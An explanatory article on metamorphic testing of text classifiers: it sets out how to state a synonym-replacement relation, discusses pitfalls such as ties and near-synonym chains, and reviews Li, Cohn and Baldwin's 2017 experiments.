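# Testing whether a text classifier keeps its answer when words are replaced by synonyms

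## Why text classifiers are tested by comparing their answers

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed list of classes. Spam filters do this with email. Sentiment classifiers sort film reviews by whether the reviewer liked the film. A classifier can also sort emergency text messages by the action they call for, an example from Wellesley College course slides. Developers usually test a classifier by running it on texts that someone has already labeled with the right class. Another kind of test doesn't require knowing the right class. The tester replaces a word in the text with a synonym, runs the classifier again and checks whether the class is still the same.

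### From scores to a class

A classifier computes a score for every class on its list, and the class with the highest score becomes the predicted class. O'Connor (2024), in *Logistic Regression for Text Classification*, describes a simple design of this kind. The program counts the words in the text and ignores their order. For every pairing of a word with a class it holds a number, the weight, and the score of a class is the sum of the weights of the words that occur, each multiplied by its count. Take the one-line review "A dull film with a fine cast", two classes, and some made-up weights ("a" and "with" have weight zero):

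| Word | Weight for "positive" | Weight for "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| film | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| fine | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| cast | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 2.2 |

The softmax then turns these sums into positive numbers that add up to 1 and can be read as probabilities. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each sum and divides each result by the total of the results. This gives 0.57 for "positive" and 0.43 for "negative", so the predicted class is "positive" by a small margin. Neural networks compute their sums through a much longer calculation, in which word order does matter, but the last step is commonly the same. *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models* (Manino, Rozanova and colleagues, 2022) treats this row of softmax scores as a classifier's output (NLP is natural language processing, the handling of human language by software).

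### The oracle problem

The two numbers don't show whether "positive" is the right class for the review. To check that, a tester needs a test oracle, a procedure that tells correct output from incorrect. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. If a person has already labelled the review, the label serves as the oracle. Without a label, the tester faces the oracle problem, which means there is no practical way to tell whether the program's output is correct.

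Plenty of software unrelated to language has the same problem. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the examples of complicated numerical simulations and the code that a compiler generates. Barr and colleagues quote Weyuker's older description of programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". A text classifier fits that description rather well, since its owner runs it to learn the classes of incoming texts.

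Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) point out in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* that, for language in particular, new text is abundant but labels are limited and expensive because they have to come from people. A tester can collect a hundred thousand new reviews in an afternoon and still not know how many of them the classifier got right.

Two other ways to test a classifier are of limited use. The tester can inspect each output on its own, for instance by checking that the scores add up to 1. This catches arithmetic errors but doesn't show whether the class is right. The tester can also build a second classifier independently and compare the two, which Barr and colleagues discuss as a pseudo-oracle. But two classifiers that learned from the same reviews may well make the same mistakes, and building a second one takes much more work than running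 the first one twice.

### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing runs the same program twice, on related inputs, and compares the results. Segura and colleagues explain it with a program that computes sines. Suppose the program returns −0.5365 for the input 12 (in radians). Few people could say offhand whether that is right. But sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*) for every number *x*, so the tester runs the program again on π − 12, which is about −8.858. If the two results match, apart from rounding, the program passes. If the second result is −0.41, at least one of the two is wrong, and the tester has found a fault without looking up a sine.

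Barr and colleagues class such checks as partial oracles because they can expose some wrong outputs but cannot show that an output is right. For example, a program that returned 0 for every input would also pass.

The sine program became the standard illustration later. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced the method in a technical report, *Metamorphic Testing*, using other examples. They started from a different complaint, that testers learn from the tests a program fails but tend to put aside the ones it passes, although a passed test may still be useful for finding errors. They proposed turning each passed test into new ones, aimed at errors the old test could have missed. They chose the word "metamorphic" because the new test cases evolve from the old.

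One of their examples closely resembles the synonym test. Swapping two equations in a system of linear equations cannot change the solution. Chen and colleagues wrote a program for solving such systems with a deliberate mistake in one starting value. On a small system it found the correct solution, so putting that solution back into the equations would not have revealed the mistake. After they swapped two of the equations, the program reported that the system had no solution, which exposed the mistake.

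They also noted that the method works where no oracle is available, including on software already in use, whose output normally goes unchecked because there is too much of it. This is now the main reason to use the method. It also doesn't require numerical outputs defined by an exact formula. Segura and colleagues describe a test of a search engine in which adding a keyword to a query should never increase the number of results. The query "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380, so the search engine passed, and nobody had to know the correct number of results for either query.

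### The same test on a film review

Suppose the simple classifier described above gives "movie" a weight of 0.4 for the positive class and 0.5 for the negative class. Replacing "film" with "movie" in "A dull film with a fine cast" changes the sums to 2.0 and 2.5. The softmax scores become 0.38 and 0.62, so the predicted class changes from "positive" to "negative".

A reader would put both versions of the review in the same class, but the classifier put them in different classes, so at least one of its answers is wrong. The tester can conclude this without deciding whether the review should count as positive, which is debatable.

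Such a fault can arise in the simple design because "film" and "movie" have separate weights, and nothing in the arithmetic ties them together. If "film" appeared more often in the favourable reviews the classifier learned from, its weight will probably push the result towards favourable. Neural classifiers tend to represent words of similar meaning by similar numbers, which ought to help but doesn't guarantee the same answer. Manino and colleagues cite work from 2019 and 2020 in which synonym replacement produced texts that mislead such models.

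The sine program's test relies on a theorem, that sin(*x*) equals sin(π − *x*), whereas replacing "film" with "movie" relies on a judgement about English. That judgement is right for most film reviews but wrong for a sentence about a film of grease on a lens. A changed answer therefore counts against the classifier only as far as the tester can vouch for the replacement. Someone still has to judge each kind of change, but only once, and can then apply it to as many texts as are available. This saves the work of judging every text, but it is also the source of most of the things that can go wrong with the test.

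### Source inputs, follow-up inputs and the meaning of "single-input"

The original text is the source input, and the text that the tester makes from it is the follow-up input. (Segura and colleagues make the same distinction but write "test case" instead of "input".) Manino and colleagues define source inputs as those the tester may choose freely, for example by drawing them from a dataset, and follow-up inputs as those computed from the source inputs by a fixed rule. In the sine example, 12 is the source input and π − 12 is the follow-up input. In the review example, the review with "film" is the source input and the review with "movie" is the follow-up input.

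A large language model is a general text-generating model, so to use it as a classifier, people give it the review along with an instruction to classify it. Cho and colleagues keep the instruction identical in both runs and change only the review, because otherwise a different answer might be due to the wording of the instruction.

In practice, testers can't use just any source input. Random numbers work for the sine program, but random strings of letters don't form film reviews, so testers take their source inputs from real text. Segura and colleagues note that a relation may also have preconditions that rule out some source inputs. A review in which no word has an acceptable synonym yields no follow-up input and is left out of the test.

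In the synonym test, the tester freely chooses only one text at a time and derives the second from it. Manino and colleagues call relations of this sort single-input, a slightly confusing name because the classifier still processes both texts.

When each test starts from a single source input, the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of texts, *k*, which is written O(*k*). Using several variants of each text multiplies the number of tests by a constant, but it still grows in proportion to *k*. For example, a thousand reviews with five variants each make 5,000 pairs. Testing them takes 6,000 runs of the classifier, because each original review needs only one run if the classifier always gives the same output for the same text. When a test compares two source inputs with each other, the number of tests grows with the square of *k*. Manino and colleagues formed more than 112 million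 pairs this way from 10,605 film reviews.

### Other changes that should leave the class alone

Synonym replacement is one of several robustness tests, which check that a small change to the input does not change the output. Manino and colleagues sort these changes by the size of the unit they affect. At the character level, testers imitate typing errors by swapping neighbouring letters or substituting a letter from the next key on the keyboard. Synonym replacement works at the word level. At the sentence level, testers append irrelevant material, such as a random web address, or paraphrase the whole text. A typing error produces a string that may not have been in the classifier's training data, while a synonym is an ordinary, correctly spelled word, so a changed answer suggests a problem with how the classifier handles meaning rather than noise. A paraphrase also tests meaning, but it alters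 many things at once, so the tester cannot easily tell which of them caused a failure. When only one word is replaced, the tester knows which change caused it. Some versions of synonym replacement are narrower. *Evaluation of Chinese Natural Language Processing System Based on Metamorphic Testing* has one relation for nouns and another for verbs.

### When the method reached language software

Segura and colleagues found 119 papers on metamorphic testing from 1998 to 2015, on subjects from web services to computer graphics. Researchers began applying the method to language software later. Cho and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers from January 1998 to June 2024 that combined the word "metamorphic" with a term for language software. The search returned 1,024 papers. After screening these and following up references, they kept 44 that tested a language system and stated the relations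 they used. None of the 44 was from before 2018.

They drew 191 distinct relations from them. Their online *Metamorphic Relations Catalog For Testing NLP Systems* lists 17 for text classification and 32 for sentiment analysis, with some overlap, and synonym replacement appears several times under different tasks. The most common requirement in the collection is that the output stay equivalent, which is also what the synonym test requires.

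The 2018 date probably reflects when the word "metamorphic" came into use for these tests more than when the tests began. A paper that made the same check without using the word would not have come up in the search, and Cho and colleagues also left out work that tested only for bias. Manino and colleagues take their example of synonym replacement from a 2017 paper by Yitong Li, Trevor Cohn and Timothy Baldwin, published a year before the earliest of the 44. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced the testing tool CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), describe the same idea as "prediction invariance in the presence of certain perturbations". Searching for "invariance" and "robustness" as well will therefore find many earlier tests of a particular kind of classifier that a search for "metamorphic" alone would miss.

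## Stating the relation: the change to the text and the property the output must keep

"Replace a word with a synonym and check that the class stays the same" describes the test but is too vague to carry out. Two testers following it could disagree about whether a pair of texts belongs in the test or whether a pair of outputs passes. Manino and colleagues define exactly how to compare the outputs, but the change to the text is harder to define.

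### A function, a transformation and a property

Manino and colleagues write the classifier as a function *f* that turns a text *x* into a row of softmax scores *y*, where *y*ᵢ is the score of class *i*. The transformation *T* turns the source input *x* into the follow-up input *x*′ = *T*(*x*), and the classifier's output on *x*′ is *y*′ = *f*(*x*′). The output property *P* is a condition on *y* and *y*′ that is either true or false. In the film review from earlier, *T* replaces "film" with "movie", and the scores change from *y* = (0.57, 0.43) to *y*′ = (0.38, 0.62), with the score for "positive" first.

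For the synonym test, *P* is the equivalence property:

∃*i* ∀*j* ≠ *i*: (*y*ᵢ > *y*ⱼ) ∧ (*y*′ᵢ > *y*′ⱼ)

The formula means that there is a class *i* that scores above every other class *j* in both the source output and the follow-up output. In other words, the same class must score highest both times. If *i* could differ between the outputs, the formula would only require each output to have a single highest-scoring class, and "positive" followed by "negative" would pass. For the film review, "positive" fails as a choice of *i* because 0.38 is not greater than 0.62, and "negative" fails because 0.43 is not greater than 0.57. These are the only two classes, so the pair is a violation.

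Cho and colleagues write the relation as an implication:

*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

Here *R*ᵢ is the input relation, a condition on the two texts, and *R*ₒ is the output relation, which corresponds to *P*. If the input relation holds, the output relation must hold. This implication is false only when *R*ᵢ holds and *R*ₒ does not, so a changed class counts as a violation only if the replacement was valid. If a faulty synonym list turned "film" into "grease", the implication would hold whatever the classifier returned, and the tester would learn nothing from the pair. Cho and colleagues discard such pairs.

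Both forms describe the same test, but only the implication explicitly states the condition on the texts. In the notation of Manino and colleagues, whatever *T* produces is the follow-up input, and the formula does not exclude a bad replacement. Cho and colleagues exclude bad replacements by counting a rule as an input transformation only if its results satisfy *R*ᵢ.

The meaning of an output relation such as *f*(*x*₁) = *f*(*x*₂) also depends on what the equals sign compares. Cho and colleagues test language models that answer in words, so for a classification task it compares class names. If it compared softmax scores, every score would have to match to the last decimal, and almost any replacement would break the relation.

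### What the equivalence property accepts and rejects

The table applies the property to three made-up pairs of outputs. The last column shows whether each pair satisfies a different property, that no score may change by more than 0.10.

| Source output | Follow-up output | Largest change | Equivalence property | Limit of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | 0.02 | violation | pass |
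| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.44 | pass | violation |
| (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0 | violation | pass |

The equivalence property requires only that the highest-scoring class stay the same, however much its score changes. A fall from 0.99 to 0.55 therefore passes, even though the classifier has gone from nearly certain to almost undecided.

The formula uses "greater than", so when both classes score 0.50, no *i* satisfies it and the pair fails even though the two outputs are identical. The word-counting classifier described earlier produces an exact tie when a text contains only words without weight, because both classes then have a sum of zero. Rounding creates more ties, since a program that reports two decimals turns 0.503 and 0.497 into 0.50 each. Software that must return a class often picks the first on its list, so a tester who compares class names would pass a pair that the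 formula fails.

The tester can apply one fixed tie-breaking rule to both runs or leave out source inputs whose outputs tie. Leaving them out imposes a condition on an output, so it doesn't strictly fit into *R*ᵢ, but Cho and colleagues mention a more general definition that allows it.

The formula also assumes that the highest score decides the class. Suppose a spam filter blocks a message only when the spam score exceeds 0.90. If a synonym moves the scores for spam and not-spam from (0.95, 0.05) to (0.85, 0.15), the pair passes because spam still scores highest, but the filter blocks the original message and delivers the changed one. The property should compare the program's actual decisions.

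Some violations start from a score well above the borderline, unlike the move from 0.51 to 0.49. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) ran an automated search for word swaps that would make neural classifiers misjudge film reviews. Among the reviews that an ordinarily trained classifier got right before the swaps and wrong after them, 92% had started with a score above 0.70 for the right class. For a classifier trained to withstand such swaps, the figure was 14%. Because the search looked for damaging combinations of swaps, a test with randomly chosen synonyms would probably turn up a larger share of near-ties.

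### Similarity, order and limits on the score

Manino and colleagues found only three kinds of output property in the literature. Two of these are equivalence and similarity. Similarity is written *s*(*y*, *y*′) > θ, where *s* measures how alike two outputs are and θ is a threshold the tester picks. It suits programs that answer in free text, because two answers to a question can agree without matching word for word.

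The threshold is the weak point. Cho and colleagues started from 0.6, a value inspired by earlier work, then inspected pairs of answers by hand and settled on 0.8 for relations that require similar answers and 0.4 for relations that require different ones. These thresholds kept 75% of the genuine faults in the preliminary set they inspected. A classifier with a fixed list of classes doesn't need a threshold, because its class names can be checked for an exact match.

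The order property, *s*(*y*) < *s*(*y*′), requires a score to move in a known direction. For example, adding "I am very happy" to a review should raise its positive score. Replacing a word with a synonym has no expected direction, so the order property is of little use here. A tester could deliberately replace a weak word with a stronger one, such as "good" with "superb", but that would be a different test.

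A limit on score change is a kind of similarity property. The tester picks a tolerance ε and requires that no score move by more than ε. In the table above, a limit of 0.10 reverses all three verdicts. A score limit is the better choice when somebody uses the scores themselves, for example to rank reviews or to send the uncertain ones to a person. But ε is hard to justify because near-synonyms differ in strength, and a classifier that lowers the positive score slightly when "superb" becomes "good" is behaving correctly. Equivalence avoids this problem and is the natural property when users only see the class. A tester can require both properties but should count the two kinds of failure separately.

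### A replacement only has to keep the class

The equivalence property makes sense only if the two texts belong in the same class. Let *c*(*x*) be the true class of a text *x*, the one a competent reader would assign for the task at hand. *T* must satisfy *c*(*T*(*x*)) = *c*(*x*), whatever class *c*(*x*) is.

A synonym replacement must keep the text's correct class, which is a weaker requirement than keeping its whole meaning. Replacing "spaniel" with "dog" loses information, but it rarely affects whether a review is favourable. The requirement is also stricter in one way, because a very close synonym can still change the class if the task depends on the difference between the two words. For example, "children" and "kids" are interchangeable for a sentiment classifier but not for one that sorts texts into formal and informal.

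Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues (2022), in *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification*, divide changes to a text into two kinds. An invariant change keeps the label, while a sibylvariant change alters it in a way the tester knows beforehand, as when "I love pizza" becomes "I hate pizza". They stress that whether a transformation is invariant or sibylvariant depends on the task. Swapping a word for its opposite alters the sentiment of a text but generally not its topic. Inserting random words also generally keeps the topic, but it changes the answer if the task is to judge whether the text is grammatical.

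Their catalogue has separate sentiment and topic entries for each transformation, and it lists synonym replacement as invariant for both. That seems too strong a claim for sentiment. Take the sentence "I still tell friends how inexpensive the food was" and replace "inexpensive" with "cheap". A topic classifier should file both versions under restaurants, so *T* is valid for topic. Its validity for sentiment is doubtful, because "inexpensive" praises the price while "cheap" may be a complaint about the quality.

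If a change reliably alters the class, the tester can still use it by requiring the two outputs to differ. Cho and colleagues found that this requirement, "difference", was the second most common in their collection. The swap from "inexpensive" to "cheap" doesn't qualify for that either. Some readers would see a change of sentiment and others wouldn't, so the tester can't firmly expect the outputs to match or to differ, and should drop the swap from a sentiment test.

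### How many replacements, and counted from where

Manino and colleagues describe the transformation as "replace any word of the input with a synonym". This sets no limit on the number of words replaced, and their example, a sentence about a cat on a mat, changes three words out of six. A limit is necessary because replacements that are harmless one at a time can change the meaning when combined. "A simple, unusual, inexpensive film" sounds like mild praise, and it more or less still does if "odd" replaces "unusual". Replacing all three adjectives can give "a simplistic, odd, cheap film", which is a bad review.

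*SAFER* (2020), which deals with proving that a classifier withstands word swaps, has a rule that a tester could copy almost unchanged. Each word has a fixed set of synonyms, and the follow-up input is the source input with at most *R* of its *L* words replaced, each by a synonym from its set. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) measures the size of a change in much the same way, by the L₀ distance, which is the number of positions at which the two texts have different words.

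The limit can also be a share of the text. Three words are half of a six-word sentence but just over 1% of an average review in IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews. Harel-Canada and colleagues put the average length of these reviews at 234 words. A test on texts of very different lengths probably needs both a share and a count.

Counting changed positions does not limit how far a word's meaning can drift. If a program replaces "inexpensive" with "cheap" and then "cheap" with "crummy", the L₀ distance is still 1 because only one position has changed, but the word has moved two steps in meaning. Jia and colleagues found this problem in an earlier search method by Alzantot and colleagues (2018), which looked up the permitted substitutes for the current version of the text before each swap. The same word could change repeatedly, and the meaning drifted. It was also hard to say which texts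 the method allowed, since one swap could permit or forbid another elsewhere in the sentence. Jia and colleagues chose the permitted substitutes using only the original sentence and ruled out repeated swaps.

The search could change every word in a review once. In one of the failures, it had changed 15 words, including three that turned "The creature looked very cheesy" into "The creature seemed supremely dorky". Judging whether 15 swaps together keep the class is much harder than judging whether one swap does.

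### Chains of near-synonyms

Suppose a tester requires that replacing any word in any text with a near-synonym leave the predicted class unchanged. Let *x*₀, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ be a series of texts, each made from the one before it by a single swap, and let *f* now stand for the predicted class. If the classifier satisfies the relation at every step, then *f*(*x*₀) = *f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₁) = *f*(*x*₂) and so on, so *f*(*x*₀) = *f*(*x*ₙ). But near-synonymy isn't transitive, because small changes in meaning can add up over several swaps. The classifier would therefore have to give the same class to every text reachable by a chain of swaps, however far the meaning had drifted.

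A chain of this kind can be very short:

1. I still tell friends how inexpensive the food was.
2. I still tell friends how cheap the food was.
3. I still tell friends how crummy the food was.

Both links come from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by shared meaning. WordNet puts "cheap" and "inexpensive" in a group defined as "relatively low in price or charging low prices". Open English WordNet, a version of the same database, puts "cheap" with "crummy", "cheesy" and "tinny" in a group defined as "of very poor quality; flimsy". An ordinary thesaurus would work as well, since the thesaurus.com entry for "cheap" also covers both meanings.

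The first sentence is praise and the last is a complaint, so a classifier that gets both right has to change its answer at one of the two steps. The test would record that change as a violation. The fault is in the relation, because at least one of the swaps must have changed the true class. Which one did depends on how a reader takes the word "cheap" in the middle sentence.

Counting from the source input keeps a single test from comparing "inexpensive" with "crummy", but it doesn't repair the relation. A customer may well have written the sentence with "cheap", which is only one step from "crummy". Complete chains are rare in a sample of real reviews, because two texts rarely differ by exactly one word, but each bad link can still do harm on its own. The remedy is to remove the link from that task's substitution set, or to restrict the relation to sentences where the link is safe.

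Bad links affect many words. Jia and colleagues considered guaranteeing consistent answers by making a classifier treat all neighbouring words as the same word. Each word's neighbours were up to eight of the closest words in a numerical map of word meanings, adjusted to keep opposites far apart. Following the links from neighbour to neighbour put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into a single group. That group contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", so a sentiment classifier that treated all its words alike would be useless.

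Dictionaries made by people have the same structure. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* reports that synonym links in the Merriam-Webster dictionary connect 22,311 of the 23,279 words that have any synonym, with an average path of 4.5 steps between two words. In *Topology of the conceptual network of language*, Motter, de Moura and colleagues found an average path of about three steps in a looser thesaurus of 30,244 words. They attribute the short paths to words with several meanings, such as "nature", which links "universe" to "character".

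These figures overstate the danger somewhat, since they concern single words, and many of the swaps would make an actual sentence nonsensical. A substitution set that records which meaning of a word it covers would also break the chain at "cheap". But the meaning could still drift from "excellent" through "good", "decent" and "passable" to "mediocre", since all five words rate quality and each is fairly close to the next.

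Manino and colleagues met a similar difficulty when they tested a model that predicts whether two words are synonyms. They required that if the model links A to B and B to C, it also links A to C. For English, the model failed in 81% of cases. Some of those failures may be correct answers, because a good model should link "inexpensive" to "cheap" and "cheap" to "crummy" but not "inexpensive" to "crummy". It is unclear how many failures are of this kind, but a rate that high probably includes many real errors too.

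### What a written relation must specify

Small differences in how a relation is worded make different tests. Cho and colleagues treat replacing any word, replacing only nouns, and replacing words in just one part of the input as separate relations, since each may reveal different faults. The checklist below gives an example entry for each point, based on a sentiment test on restaurant reviews.

| Point to specify | Possible entry |
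|---|---|
| Task and classes | Sentiment: "positive" or "negative" |
| How scores become a class | The higher score decides; leave out reviews whose source output is a tie |
| Source inputs | Unedited customer reviews in English with at least one word on the substitution list |
| Words that may change | Nouns and adjectives, but not names or words inside quotations |
| Substitution set | A fixed list that states the meaning covered, e.g. "inexpensive" (low in price): "affordable", "low-priced" |
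| Grounds for assuming that the class stays the same | Two readers checked each swap in sample reviews, for sentiment only |
| Number of replacements | At most two, counted from the source input; no position changes twice |
| Other edits | "A" and "an" adapt to the new word and don't count; everything else stays fixed, including any instruction to a language model |
| Output property | Equivalence of the predicted class, with no limit on score change |
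| Pairs that break these conditions | Discard them; count them neither as passes nor as violations |

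## The reference case: synonym replacement in Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2017)

In *Robust Training under Linguistic Adversity*, Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2017) proposed a way to train text classifiers. They altered the training texts, partly by replacing words with near-synonyms, so that a classifier would learn from many wordings of the same content. Five years later, Manino and colleagues recast the word replacement as a test, in an appendix that presents it as an example of "robustness relations from the literature". Li, Cohn and Baldwin reported accuracies but did not compare a classifier's answers before and after a replacement.

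### How a training method became a test relation

The training method and the test both assume that the altered text belongs in the same class as the original, or *c*(*T*(*x*)) = *c*(*x*). Suppose a person has labelled a review "positive" and a program then swaps one of its words. If the assumption holds, the classifier can be trained on the new version with the same label, and a test can require it to give both versions the same answer. Li and colleagues warned that paraphrasing or summarising a whole text can easily make its label wrong, so they kept their changes of meaning to single words.

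Manino and colleagues sorted earlier work by its transformation *T* and its output property *P*. A training method has a *T* but no *P*, so they added the equivalence property in the appendix themselves. They cite the 2017 paper for synonym replacement and paraphrasing, but not as evidence that synonym swaps can mislead a classifier.

The appendix words the property like this:

*y* = *f*(*x*) ∧ ∃*i* ∀*j* ≠ *i* (*y*ᵢ > *y*ⱼ) ∧ (*y*′ᵢ > *y*′ⱼ)

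This formula is the equivalence property with an extra condition at the front, that *y* is the classifier's output on the source input. It omits the matching condition for the follow-up input, *y*′ = *f*(*x*′), so read literally, the formula allows *y*′ to be any row of scores. The omission is almost certainly shorthand, but a tester who turns the formula into code needs both conditions.

The transformation used by Li and colleagues differs from the one in the appendix more than the property does. The appendix allows any word to change. Their program skipped some kinds of words entirely, picked replacements at random and often kept the original word. It could therefore produce a different text each time it ran on the same sentence, whereas *T* in the appendix seems to give one result per text.

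The relation now appears in the literature without the training method. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, uses it to explain what a metamorphic relation is. In its example, replacing a "sentiment-preserving word" with its synonym should not change the predicted sentiment. The quoted phrase is a bit vague, but it suggests that some words are unsuitable for replacement, a restriction the appendix lacks.

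### How the program chose a replacement

Li and colleagues first ran software that labels each word's part of speech and marks named entities, such as the names of people and places. They then allowed replacements only for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs outside named entities. In "The film drags once they reach Paris", they could replace "film", "drags" and "reach", but not the named entity "Paris" or the words "the", "once" and "they", which have a mainly grammatical role here and are called function words.

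The program then collected candidate replacements for each remaining word. Li and colleagues tried two sources separately, WordNet and a set of counter-fitted word vectors. From WordNet they took the synonyms for every meaning of the word, even meanings that did not fit the sentence. Counter-fitted word vectors represent words as rows of numbers, adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and opposites far apart.

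A language model then scored each candidate in its place in the sentence. This was not a chatbot but a much simpler statistical model from a speech recognition toolkit, and its score reflects how usual a sequence of words is in English. The program combined these scores with a fixed number α between 0 and 1. If *w* is the original word and its candidates *w*₁ to *w*ₙ have the scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the probabilities are:

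*p*(*w*) = α

*p*(*w*ᵢ) = (1 − α) × *s*ᵢ / (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ)

The program draws either the original word or one of its candidates at random. The original word has probability α, and the candidates split the rest in proportion to their scores. Suppose α = 0.5 and the word is "film", with candidates "movie" and "picture" that have made-up scores of 0.03 and 0.01. "Movie" has three quarters of the total score, so it gets three quarters of the remaining 0.5, which is 0.375, and "picture" gets 0.125.

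| | "film" | "movie" | "picture" |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 (low rate of replacement) | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| α = 0 (high rate of replacement) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

With α = 0, every word that passes the filter and has a candidate must change. Function words, names and words without candidates stay the same, so the sentence keeps its basic structure.

The formula gives the program no way to reject a bad candidate. If "movie" scored 0.0003 and "picture" 0.0001 because neither fitted the sentence, the probabilities would be the same as before. If a word's only candidate is poor, the program still uses it half the time at α = 0.5 and every time at α = 0.

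The score also measures how common the wording is, not whether the meaning is preserved. In "I still tell friends how inexpensive the food was", the language model may well score "cheap" higher than "inexpensive" because people write "cheap" more often. The program scores each candidate with the rest of the sentence in its original form, so the scores don't reflect the other swaps.

The program also doesn't limit the number of replacements. In a sentence with eight replaceable words that all have candidates, it replaces four on average at α = 0.5 and has a 1 in 256 chance of leaving the sentence unchanged. At α = 0 it replaces all eight. A tester who borrows the procedure has to add a limit on replacements and a way to reject candidates.

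These faults do much less harm in training than in a test. Li and colleagues drew new replacements in every pass through the training data, so a bad version of a sentence appeared in one pass and probably not in the next. They even suggested that the imprecision of another of their programs, which shortened sentences rather crudely, might help. In a test, each bad swap produces a pair of texts that may be counted as a violation.

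### The experiment

The classifier was a convolutional neural network, a common design for text at the time. It represents each word by 300 numbers and slides pattern detectors, called filters, along the sentence. Each filter covers three, four or five words at a time. The network keeps each filter's strongest response and computes its softmax scores from those 384 values.

Li and colleagues used four collections of labelled text. MR contains sentences from film reviews and CR contains customer reviews of products, both sorted into positive and negative. Subj separates subjective sentences from objective ones. SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, also contains sentences from film reviews, and they used it with two classes. In two cross-domain experiments, they trained the network on MR and tested it on CR, then the reverse. Reviews of cameras or DVD players contain many words that rarely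 or never appear in film reviews.

Besides the two kinds of word swap, Li, Cohn and Baldwin tried two changes to sentence structure. One program parsed each sentence and generated a paraphrase from the parse, mostly by changing the word order. The other removed less important parts of the sentence. A combined version picked one of the four methods at random each time a sentence came up, with α = 0.5 for the word swaps. For comparison, they trained the network on unaltered text (the baseline) and with word dropout, a standard technique that blanks out random words during training.

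The table gives the percentage of test texts that each version of the network classified correctly.

| Training method | MR | CR | Subj | SST | MR to CR | CR to MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80.4 | 82.6 | 92.4 | 84.5 | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| Word dropout | 80.1 | 82.4 | 92.6 | 84.5 | 67.7 | 67.4 |
| Paraphrased sentences | 80.0 | 82.8 | 92.9 | 84.4 | 68.1 | 67.3 |
| Shortened sentences | 79.5 | 83.1 | 93.2 | 84.3 | 68.1 | 67.5 |
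| WordNet, α = 0.5 | 80.9 | 83.2 | 93.1 | 84.3 | 68.5 | 67.3 |
| WordNet, α = 0 | 81.2 | 83.8 | 92.9 | 84.6 | 67.9 | 67.5 |
| Counter-fitted vectors, α = 0.5 | 79.8 | 82.7 | 92.6 | 84.1 | 68.9 | 67.3 |
| Counter-fitted vectors, α = 0 | 76.2 | 78.9 | 91.0 | 80.3 | 67.4 | 64.2 |
| All four methods combined | 81.4 | 84.3 | 93.6 | 84.8 | 68.4 | 67.4 |

WordNet swaps at the high rate beat the baseline in all six columns, though by only 0.1 points on SST. At the low rate, they fell slightly below it on SST. The combined version did best in all four columns where the training and test texts came from the same collection. This is a little surprising on MR, because three of the four methods it combines scored below the baseline there when used alone.

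Most of these gains are about a point or less, and the published table has no margins of error. Li, Cohn and Baldwin's earlier paper, *Learning Robust Representations of Text* (2016), allows a rough check because they trained nearly the same network on unaltered text from the same collections. Their 2016 baseline scored 80.5 on MR, 83.2 on CR and 93.1 on Subj. The CR and Subj scores differ from the 2017 baseline by 0.6 and 0.7 points, with no synonyms involved. When trained on CR and tested on MR, the baseline scored 61.0 in 2016 and 67.2 in 2017. Differences of a few tenths of a point in the table are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

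The drop for counter-fitted vectors at α = 0, 4.2 points of accuracy on both MR and SST, is too large to dismiss in this way. Li and colleagues attributed it to training the vectors on only 10,000 sentences of English news, far less text than the network's own word representations came from. By their account, the vectors therefore covered fewer of the words in the reviews, and the program made unsuitable swaps. They didn't test this explanation separately. A word missing from the vectors would presumably have stayed in place, so the harm more likely came from words that the vectors included but whose nearest available neighbours were poor substitutes.

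The rate of replacement also mattered. At α = 0.5, the same vectors lowered the score on MR by only 0.6 points and gave the best result in the table for training on MR and testing on CR. At this rate, the network still trained on each original word about half the time. At α = 0, it trained on the substitutes and then had to classify test sentences written in the original words.

Li, Cohn and Baldwin's explanation for the success of WordNet makes it harder to cite the paper in support of using WordNet synonyms in a test. They suggested that a swap sometimes replaced a common word with a rare one, which had much the same effect as blanking the word out. At other times it replaced one common word with another, which helped the network learn which words are alike. After training on CR, the three words closest to "superior" in the baseline network's representation were "inferior", "exceptional"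 and "excellent", in that order. When the training included WordNet swaps, the three closest were "exceptional", "excellent" and "unmatched".

That is encouraging, but it is only one word. If the first half of the explanation is right, some WordNet swaps helped because the replacement was so rare that it gave the network almost no information. A swap like that may help training even if the replacement is useless as a synonym, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the substitutes were good ones.

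These figures are now mainly of historical interest. By 2022, Manino and colleagues were running their own sentiment tests on RoBERTa, a much larger network pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled text. We can't predict how such a model reacts to a synonym from the few points a small convolutional network gained or lost in 2017.

### What the accuracies leave out

Li and colleagues altered the training texts and then measured accuracy against human labels on unaltered test texts, so the table doesn't show how often a synonym changed the predicted class, even for the 2017 network.

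Measuring accuracy both before and after the synonym swaps doesn't show how many answers changed. A classifier might sort 100 reviews into two classes and get 80 right both times. If it gets the same 80 right, no answer has changed. If its 20 errors after the swaps are all on reviews it got right before, 40 answers have changed, because it now gets the 20 reviews it first got wrong right. With 80% accuracy both times, the violation rate can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 40%.

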